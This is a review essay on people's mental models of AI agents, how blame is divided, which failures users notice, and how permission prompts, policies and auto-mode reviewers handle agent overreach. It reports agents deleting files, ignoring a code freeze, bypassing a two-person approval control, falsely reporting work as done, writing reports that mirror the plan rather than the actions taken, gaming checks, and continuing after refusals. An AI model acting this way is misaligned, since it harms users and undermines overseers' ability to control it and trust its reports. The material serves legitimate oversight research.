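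Preferring an empathic apology does not show that someone believes the chatbot has a mind. People who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more likely to prefer the empathic version, but so were people who thought chatbots had less ability to think, plan or understand feelings. Most participants described chatbots as programs without emotions or consciousness. This fits the student who thanked a model while calling it a mathematical framework. Ashktorab and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and Song, which found that human-like agents restored trust better by blaming themselves and machine-like agents by blaming something external, though an agent can do either regardless of the true cause.

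### Who gets the blame

When an agent does serious harm, people have to divide the blame between the agent and those who built or used it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story about a widely used AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. A user had asked it to "generate money quickly" without mentioning banks or crime, and the AI chose hacking as the best way to do it. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2), more to blame (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee the result (67.9 against 38.1).

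Later studies varied who chose the goal and the method, and then had the AI and the human trade places. New participants read each version:

| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
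| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When Brown ordered the hack, people blamed him far more than the AI that broke into the accounts. They seem to have seen the AI as a program carrying out a command. They judged it more like a person when it chose the method itself. Also giving it its own goal of gaining influence in society made no further difference.

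A human who carried out an order from the AI got nearly twice as much blame (87) as the AI got for carrying out an order from a human (47). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human could have refused. Humans also got more blame for a vague request, with a user who only asked the AI for money scoring 50 and an AI that made the same request of a human scoring 26.

One further study added the company that developed the AI, which had either ignored the results of its safety tests or not run them. People gave the developer a large share of the responsibility. When the AI had chosen the method, adding the developer significantly lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed ratings of the AI. Another study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. If the user had only asked for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28,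 though his request was the same. The tool got more blame (79) than the model that had directed it (70). Splitting the system into parts mainly moved attention away from the user, rather than encouraging a more mechanical view of the AI.

The wording of the stories favoured the person-like view. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously" to hack the bank, so their ratings partly reflect that wording. Asking participants how much blame the AI deserves also presupposes that it can deserve some. They were judging a stranger's dramatic case rather than a failure they had experienced themselves, and nobody asked what they would do about it. Someone who gives the AI 74 out of 100 for blame might scold it, stop using it or take away its internet access, but only removing access would be likely to prevent another hack by an agent already at work.

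Even so, the pattern helps explain the reactions to the incidents of 2026. Yue had given her agent an explicit limit, and most headline writers blamed the agent. The developer who lost 48,000 files had kept no remote backup, and Reddit users blamed the developer. In each case, people blamed the party that seemed to have made a choice, but that doesn't establish what caused the deletion. A dropped rule or a misread link involves no choice to disobey, so neither fits very well on a scale of blame.

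People agree less about who is responsible when the harm is milder. In interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one manipulative, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot gave references that appeared to be invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for believing extravagant flattery, and one participant said such users "just blindly trust" the model.

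People viewed chatbots differently depending on the behaviour. They saw a fake licence number as a design decision and invented references as a fault in the model. Both are reasonable first guesses, but they can be wrong because the replies look the same whether a company asked for the behaviour or training produced it by accident. Several participants noticed this and said they could not tell whom to blame. Most participants were young, and the interviewer explained the manipulation to anyone who had missed it, so the interviews are weak evidence of whom users would blame unprompted.

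### The case for describing models in human terms

So far, the person-like view has mostly misled people, but the best argument for it is that it often works. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people usually act in line with their beliefs and desires. Developers then train them to behave like a helpful assistant with a stable character. A model trained this way may well act as if it had beliefs and goals, whatever is going on inside it, and users can predict it quickly by reasoning in those terms. No one in ordinary use could predict it from its weights and token probabilities instead.

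*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that describing a model in human terms can help predict what it does. The researchers asked models to judge how probable various things were and, separately, to make decisions that should depend on those probabilities. They inferred what each model "believed" from its probability answers alone, then used that to predict its decisions. This worked well for highly capable models in all three areas tested. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' choices and ordered pairs of choices correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable in this way. If the trend continues, human terms will become more useful as models improve.

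This result is compatible with that of He and colleagues, whose participants predicted GPT-4o badly by treating it as human. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes the model's supposed beliefs and preferences from its own earlier answers, while He's participants took them from themselves and other people. A user can say that a model "wants to finish the task" and predict it well if they base this on how the model has behaved on such tasks before. Users go wrong when they assume the model has the rest of a human character too, for example that if it wants to finish, it also worries about deleting files or would be embarrassed to be caught.

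Researchers disagree about how well a model's past behaviour predicts its behaviour in new situations. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models generalise more from similar wording than from similar meaning. Two requests can share nearly all their words and mean opposite things, and older language models in particular have often treated "good" and "bad" as closely related. On this view, a model that gives human-like answers to a familiar moral question may not do so when a few important words are changed. A user who thought of the model in human terms would expect the answer to change, but it might stay the same.

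Even specialists can be too quick to expect a language model to behave like a person. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers who use language models in place of human volunteers may see that a model's answers match people's on one task and assume they will also match on related tasks. The paper cites a review of 53 such studies, only one of which had compared the models with people on new scenarios. A match on familiar material could come from the training data, so it is weak evidence about anything else. The evidence on inferred beliefs is better in this respect because the researchers in that work tested their predictions on decisions they had set aside.

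Philosophers disagree about what a model's success in long conversations would show. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss an argument by Cappelen and Dever about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. People who talked to ELIZA soon lost the impression that something was speaking to them, but with current models the impression survives. Cappelen and Dever think this sets current models apart. Freire and colleagues reply that models can still lose accuracy in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only strengthen the illusion. They accept "as-if" descriptions of goals and memory where a system's behaviour supports them, but want separate evidence for each further claim, such as that the system understands or is morally responsible.

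A user who only wants to predict what an agent will do can leave most of those questions open, but needs to know which failures the human terms predict. The terms work well for workarounds like those Anthropic reported, but badly when the cause lies outside anything the model could be said to believe or want. "It knows it must ask before deleting" described Yue's agent well until compaction probably removed the rule. Sampling creates a similar difficulty, because an agent with the same apparent beliefs can act differently from one run to the next.

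## What people who delegate to agents report and notice

Users who predict an agent's behaviour from its past behaviour can use only what they noticed. When people delegate a task, the agent takes many steps on its own before returning a result, so much of what goes wrong happens out of sight. Complaints, chat records, surveys and news reports are therefore better evidence of which failures people notice than of how often agents fail.

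### What people complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, a team mostly from Microsoft collected 163,487 posts written by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026. The team looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect or want, even if the result is good. They excluded outages, general complaints and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough.

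People care about how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and colleagues (2026) had 20 students use OpenClaw for everyday tasks. The students regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated its output as successful.

To build a list of failure types, one of the Reddit researchers read posts in each community until they had found 15 that described a failure. The team sorted these 120 posts into categories, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 search progressively larger samples for types they had missed. These searches added six types, and the team stopped when a further search added none. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

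GPT-5.1 then read the whole collection, copied out each passage that described a failure, and gave it a category and a confidence score. A confidence cut-off of 0.7 left 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total, which described 6,623 failures. The largest category was continuing without making progress (15.4%), followed by violating an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from an agreed plan (11.5%) and falsely reporting work as done (10.3%). One user, for example, found that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so.

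To check the classifier, two researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its answers. Averaged across categories, 95% of its labels were right, and it found 66% of the failures the researchers had found. The 66% is probably too high, because the classifier had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts and only the other 25 were a random sample. If about 2.7% of posts describe a failure, 25 random posts would contain fewer than one on average, so the check had little chance of finding posts that the classifier had missed entirely. The 4,367 posts are therefore best treated as a minimum.

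The categories also describe what users saw, not what caused it. A post about a broken instruction goes under "instruction violation" whether the model had the rule in its context or compaction had removed it.

### Why a falling share is not a falling failure rate

MANDATE uses the term "adherence failures" for broken instructions, abandoned plans, poor planning and failure to adapt. These fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of reported failures between January 2025 and June 2026, while the share involving runaway, wasteful or unfinished work grew. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them bigger tasks.

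That is plausible, but the share alone can't show it. Suppose people report 100 failures in a month, and 31 are adherence failures. If they later report the same 100 plus 50 more cases of wasted time and money, the adherence share falls from 31% to 20.7% (31 ÷ 150), even though the number of adherence failures hasn't changed. To calculate a failure rate, the researchers would need to know how many tasks people delegated, including those that went well. Reddit posts don't provide that number, and people may stop posting about a problem once it is widely known.

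*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became less frequent per user message, but a growing share of them involved broken constraints or false progress reports.

Broken constraints can become less frequent even as they account for a growing share of developers' objections. For example, if objections fall from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and those about broken constraints fall from 3 to 2, their share rises from 30% to 40%. Part of the overall fall in episodes per message may come from a change of tools. Command-line agents had fewer than half as many episodes per message as agents built into code editors, and most of the command-line sessions came later in the period.

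Tang and colleagues could not identify a cause in 26.85% of episodes, even with access to the conversations. Users who see only the final reply have less information to judge from.

### What users remember when asked

The Reddit researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Most used agents at least daily, and about three-quarters worked in software engineering or research. The researchers first asked them to recall a time they had used an agent and say whether anything had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories.

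Each participant then read descriptions of five categories with a short scenario for each, which GPT-5.1 had written from real posts. With these prompts, at least one person recognised every category from experience. The figures for seven of them show how little the number of complaints reveals about what users have experienced:

| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
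|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user despite the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Unwarranted confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check without doing the real task | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The ranking of all 23 categories on Reddit had almost no correlation with their ranking in the survey (0.03, where 1 would mean the same order). The failures people recalled unprompted also had almost no correlation with those they had experienced (−0.06). For example, nobody mentioned flattery or excessive apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

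The researchers conclude that people struggle to recall the range of failures they have met. But the wording of the question explains some of the gap. It was about one occasion, which might have gone smoothly, and someone who can tell only one story will probably choose a deleted file over an excessive apology. Reading a vivid scenario can also make people more inclined to say they have experienced something similar. The figures are also rough because each category had so few people. A result of 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 95% among similar users.

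### Severe failures seem harder to notice

Participants rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Bypassing a security control averaged 4.24 for seriousness and exposing information 4.14, compared with 1.93 for asking permission unnecessarily. Participants tended to rate more serious categories as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). Security bypasses, consequential actions taken without asking and false reports of work were among those rated both serious and hard to notice.

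This makes sense, because flattery appears in the reply, while a command that removes a file's protection may appear only in a log. But the correlation could partly come from who did the rating. People who had only imagined a failure rated it more serious and less noticeable than people who had experienced it. Rare failures had more raters who had only imagined them, which would make those failures seem more serious and harder to notice. The survey also measured how noticeable people thought failures were, not whether anyone noticed them, and people can only report experiencing failures they caught.

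People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate similar tasks again, by nearly one point on the five-point scale. They may have found the failure manageable. But the researchers recruited people who delegate often, so anyone who gave up on agents after a serious failure was unlikely to take part.

### The remedies users choose

Participants also described what they had changed, or would change, after a failure. The most common long-term remedy was to give the agent different instructions (36% of the remedies). Others were checking its work by hand and limiting what it could do without asking. People tended to suggest tighter permissions for agents that had exceeded their authority, and manual checks for agents that had misreported their work or gamed a test.

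One participant's agent changed far more than requested. The participant called the failure only "slightly serious", but discarded all the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant also began to review every change rather than trust the agent's summary, and wrote more explicit limits on the agent's scope.

People who had experienced a failure favored new instructions and manual checks, while people who had only imagined one more often suggested permissions. The researchers call the experienced group more pragmatic. Instructions are quick to write and often enough for a mild failure. For a serious one, the inexperienced group's suggestion of permissions may be better, because software can enforce them.

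### Telling an agent to stop

Users who rely on instructions to limit an agent often rely on them to stop it too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases of news reports on AI failures. They sorted the incidents into 12 types of breakdown between people and agents, and separated low-autonomy cases, in which the user took part at each step, from high-autonomy cases, in which the agent led.

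In 81 incidents, users couldn't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent. Forty-five of these were low-autonomy cases, where users most often tried and failed to regain control through the same channel they used to give instructions. For instance, a journalist kept asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return to ordinary searches, but it kept declaring its love for him. In high-autonomy cases, the agent often broke a limit set in advance, as when Replit's agent ignored a code freeze.

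Wang and colleagues explain that an agent treats a typed prohibition like any other instruction and weighs it against the rest. The same applies to a typed "stop", so the agent may not stop when told to. People who think of the agent as a person expect it to understand and obey, while people who think of it as a program expect the word to work like a cancel button.

Attempts to stop the agent failed in 42 incidents, including the deletion of Yue's inbox. When users did regain control, it was generally from outside the conversation. In one case, neighbours called the police, who entered a man's flat and unplugged an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music at 2am. In another 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effects, and 54 of these were high-autonomy cases.

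A control outside the agent helps only if the agent can't inherit permission to bypass it. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was given an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and caused an outage of about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues recommend controls that fall between full delegation and switching the agent off. OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31, whereas a version that could search but not buy would have returned a list.

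These incidents show that a typed command can fail, but not how often, because journalists don't write about the times a user types "stop" and the agent stops. In the coding sessions, resolutions were visible in only 9% of episodes, but in 91% of those resolutions the agent corrected itself after an objection. Talking to an agent can therefore be a good way to correct it, but it is a poor choice as the only way to halt an agent that is deleting files.

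### Failures that never enter the count

In all of this evidence, somebody had to notice a failure before researchers could count it:

| Evidence | What gets counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Failures that users thought worth posting about | Routine failures; users who don't post |
| Coding sessions | Failures that developers objected to in the chat | Errors that developers fixed silently or never saw |
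| Survey of 73 users | Failures that people recognised from a description | Failures they had never noticed; people who gave up on agents |
| Incident databases | Failures that caused harm or controversy and drew coverage | Failures that organisations kept private |

Wang and colleagues classify 152 incidents as undetected failures, but someone eventually detected all of them. They also missed some published failures. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, 23 met their criteria, which suggests about 230 in the full set.

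The Reddit posts and coding sessions come mainly from people who write software, who may notice more failures than most users do. In the ordinary chats that Potts and Sudhof studied, clear signs that users had noticed a failure were most characteristic of software development. A programmer can run the code and see an error, but someone who asked for a contract summary may have no similar way to check it.

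Even programmers miss faults that produce no error message. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a fault that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed those checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Developers who do this would miss all of the hidden faults in the first study.

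Silent errors can also build up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. The best models, which were leading models in early 2026, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions, though newer models may do better. The errors were few but severe, so a user who sampled a few paragraphs could easily miss them.

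The agent's report often won't reveal such problems. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with action logs in 5,851 coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That figure makes reports look worse than they are, because users don't need to hear about every file the agent opened, and the study left out anything the agent reported before its last message. More worryingly, the further an agent had strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done, so a user who had approved the plan would read a report that seemed to show the agent had followed it.

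Reading the whole log instead is difficult. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) and found that people felt overwhelmed by long lists of actions and missed errors in them. Summaries were shorter but could hide the errors. Using a second model to check the reports is also risky. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge 99 hard-to-match claims from agents' reports, it accepted 66, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. Because of this gap, the researchers drew no conclusion about how often reports are false.

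### Learning from the visible failures

Users most often see social failures, such as flattery, and failures that waste their time. In the coding sessions, 90.5% of the episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust for developers, and just 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. A user could therefore reasonably see an agent as a person-like assistant, eager and overconfident, whose mistakes show up in conversation and end when someone points them out. Someone with this view could predict the next needless apology well, but would have little warning that the agent might bypass a security control and then report that everything went to plan.

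Suppose an agent makes 100 minor mistakes and 20 serious ones, and the user notices 90 of the minor ones but only 2 of the serious ones. Serious mistakes make up one in six of the total, but only one in 46 of those the user notices. More experience doesn't correct the user's impression that serious mistakes are rare, because the user keeps missing most of them.

Success also makes people check less. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed stopped examining an AI's work once it seemed to be "doing a good job". Another began checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it. Survey participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but people can feel confident and still miss silent faults.

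Users who check an agent's work only when something looks wrong learn mostly about obvious failures. They would get a fairer picture by also checking a few random tasks that seemed to go well, comparing the files, sent messages or account records with what they had asked for.

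## Permission prompts and user-written policies: can users catch overreach?

Checking a random sample of finished tasks shows users what an agent tends to do, but it can't prevent a purchase or a deletion. Permission controls apply before the agent acts. With a permission prompt, the software pauses the agent before an action and lets it continue only if the user approves. With a policy, the user decides in advance which kinds of action the agent may take, and the software applies those rules. Both can stop an action regardless of what the model writes, which a line in a rules file can't do. How well they prevent overreach (actions beyond what the user asked for) depends on what the user approves and which rules the user sets.

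### One day and 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared permission prompts and user-written policies with a third method, in which a language model reviews each action and passes doubtful ones to the user. The participants were 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. In August 2026, they supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

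Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 airport ride, were necessary for the day's stated goals. In the other seven, it went beyond those goals by trying to call the airport to confirm the flight, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

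One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that Claude Sonnet 5 had declined to allow by itself, which included all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the third group chose whether the assistant should go ahead automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically. All prompts described an action in the same plain words.

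| | Approve every action (34 people) | Model reviews first (44 people) | User's policy (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | At least 2.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

In the policy group, "never" rules stopped 11 of the 385 required actions, and refusals at the prompts may have stopped a few more.

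The policies blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than asking users to approve each action (95% interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than model review, though the second difference was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the policy group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the 94 participants who joined before then. Policies also did not clearly save time compared with approving each action. Yan expects the savings to grow over longer use, since people set the rules only once.

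### Why the policies let more through

Most participants used the policy to put off deciding. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let 15 attempts run automatically, and "never" rules blocked the other 31.

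The policy group also approved more of the prompts about overreach, at 66.8%, compared with 40.3% for people asked to approve every action and 46.1% for those with model review. Selection could explain part of this difference, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it. But it can't explain all of it, because 148 of the 245 attempts (60.4%) went ahead even if every automatic block is counted as a refusal. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

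Approving overreach can be reasonable, because people may welcome help they didn't request. Most participants in every group, for example, let the assistant call the airport. Even excluding that action, the policy group approved 61% of overreach prompts, compared with 32% and 40% in the other groups. Some approvals also contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day, when asked whether an assistant should do such things unasked. In 56 cases, someone in the policy group had answered "never" and later received a prompt for the matching action. They approved 24 of those prompts.

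The model-review group shows that detecting overreach isn't enough to stop it. The model referred every case to the participants, who approved nearly half. The prompts they saw described the action but left out that nobody had asked for it.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and the policy group did not differ reliably from the others. People whose policies let through 60% of the overreach felt about as much in control as people who let through 40%.

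The participants had no real money or data at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. A real policy would also need something to sort an agent's tools into categories, which Yan did by hand for the experiment. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools by their names and descriptions. Its mistakes would have let 14% of the tools in a forbidden category get past a "never" rule.

### How often people click "approve"

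Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only three commands in 100 deserved a refusal.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, would produce this drop. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick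 to approve them from the start.

Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. People probably look more carefully at commands that could delete their own work. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that auto mode still let 11% through.

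Users reject plans more often than single commands, turning down 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with, but it is also easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

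Other users reduce the number of prompts by granting standing permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

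Experienced users grant more freedom but also step in more often. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, writes that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Some experienced users may have moved from approving each action to watching for trouble. They may also be attempting harder tasks, in which more goes wrong, and the experienced group excludes people who gave up after a bad accident.

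### What practitioners watch

Software practitioners say they are more attentive than the approval rates suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but when asked how they handled individual requests, only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. The participants were volunteers describing their own behavior, so these figures may overstate how careful they are.

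Practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see, such as changed files, logs and displayed reasoning. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me", and others were unsure how an agent decided when to ask for permission or what happened to their data. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

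Participants were more careful when a request seemed risky and less careful as they got used to the agent and its prompts. About 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. But a third had become less careful about prompts over time, and 31.8% monitored an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. In the survey, 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some code said they would test that it worked and ship it without reading any of it.

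Practitioners also differ in when they supervise. In the survey, 69.2% stepped in while the agent was working, 52.3% checked the result afterwards and 50.5% set limits beforehand. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely watched an agent live. They tended to give it small tasks that it finished quickly, which made the result easier to review. People who delegate longer tasks have more reason to watch, since an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

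### Do the two views explain these habits?

Someone who thinks of an agent as being like a program might set a rule once and leave it alone, while someone who thinks of it as being like a person might treat it like a new employee, trusting it after a few easy tasks and then giving it harder ones. The studies support parts of both predictions, but none measured whether people's beliefs about the model caused their habits.

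The program-like view is partly right about permission rules, because ordinary software can apply a "never" rule every time. The risk is assuming that a rule covers exactly what its author had in mind. For example, a rule that allows Python commands looks narrow but lets an agent do almost anything. Many users have such rules, according to Anthropic's data, but they may understand the danger and want fewer interruptions. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask first", which let them decide each case as it came up instead of setting a rule and leaving it alone.

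There is better evidence that users come to trust a model as it succeeds. One of Salerno's interviewees worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". People also stop checking reliable machines, though, so this fits the program-like view just as well. Tiredness could also explain it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who knew they weren't checking properly and called it "more of a discipline problem", so correcting that person's mental model would probably change little.

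The evidence that people carry trust from easy tasks to hard ones is weaker. Yue did so with her inbox, but most practitioners said they checked more carefully when the risk was greater. Researchers could test whether seeing a model as person-like leads to misplaced trust by recording what people believe about the model, letting it succeed at easy tasks, and then having it request permission for something dangerous. Until someone does, the person-like view remains a plausible explanation for misplaced trust in agents, alongside fatigue and haste.

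### Permission and purpose

A permission covers a kind of action, not the purpose of a request, so an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user asked for. In Yan's experiment, the airport ride the user needed and the lounge pass nobody had asked for both counted as spending money, so no rule about spending could allow one and block the other. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

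Auto mode tries to check both. Its reviewing model checks whether the user authorised an action, a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. For example, "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorise an agent to delete branches on a shared server. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

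In Anthropic's earlier tests, this reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer approach, and it switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This avoids asking a tired user to approve an action that auto mode has just flagged, but makes a refusal harder to interpret. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued the task, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting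 users specify whether they are refusing one action, such as opening a password file, or any approach that needs the password.

Prompts can also show the original request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only this last step hides the violation.

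Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests using one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
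| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals between them was 7.9 points, with an interval that included zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Better presentation can also mislead people, as in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where a redesigned display of an agent's actions made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

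At 33 seconds each, reading 100 of the fuller prompts would take 55 minutes, so this screen suits a few important decisions better than a day of routine commands. In actual use, far fewer than half of the requests would be unsafe, so people might well stop reading these screens too.

The software that traced where each file came from helped more when it could block actions itself. In tests with a small open model under attack, it cut the number of runs in which a forbidden action went ahead from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 of 120. But the software needed a full record of what the agent had done. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

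### Actions that users can undo

Designers can also rely less on users to catch bad requests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on users' ability to correct them.

One way to reduce permission prompts is to confine the agent to a sandbox, where it can work without reaching anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The protection depends on someone setting the sandbox's boundary correctly.

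Another approach is to make actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and carrying out changes in stages, with closer supervision of actions that matter more. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to state whether an action can be undone and how. Practitioners already consider this. One relies on backups and prefers to do any necessary deletion by hand.

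Reversibility would have helped with only some of the overreach in Yan's experiment. A recycle bin would have saved the timesheet, and a countdown might have stopped the purchases. But an agent can't unread private messages, and other people may see a public post before the user removes it. The means of recovery also has to be out of the agent's reach, which the Git repository was not when the 48,000 files were deleted.

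## Disclosure experiments: warnings, uncertainty and multiple answers

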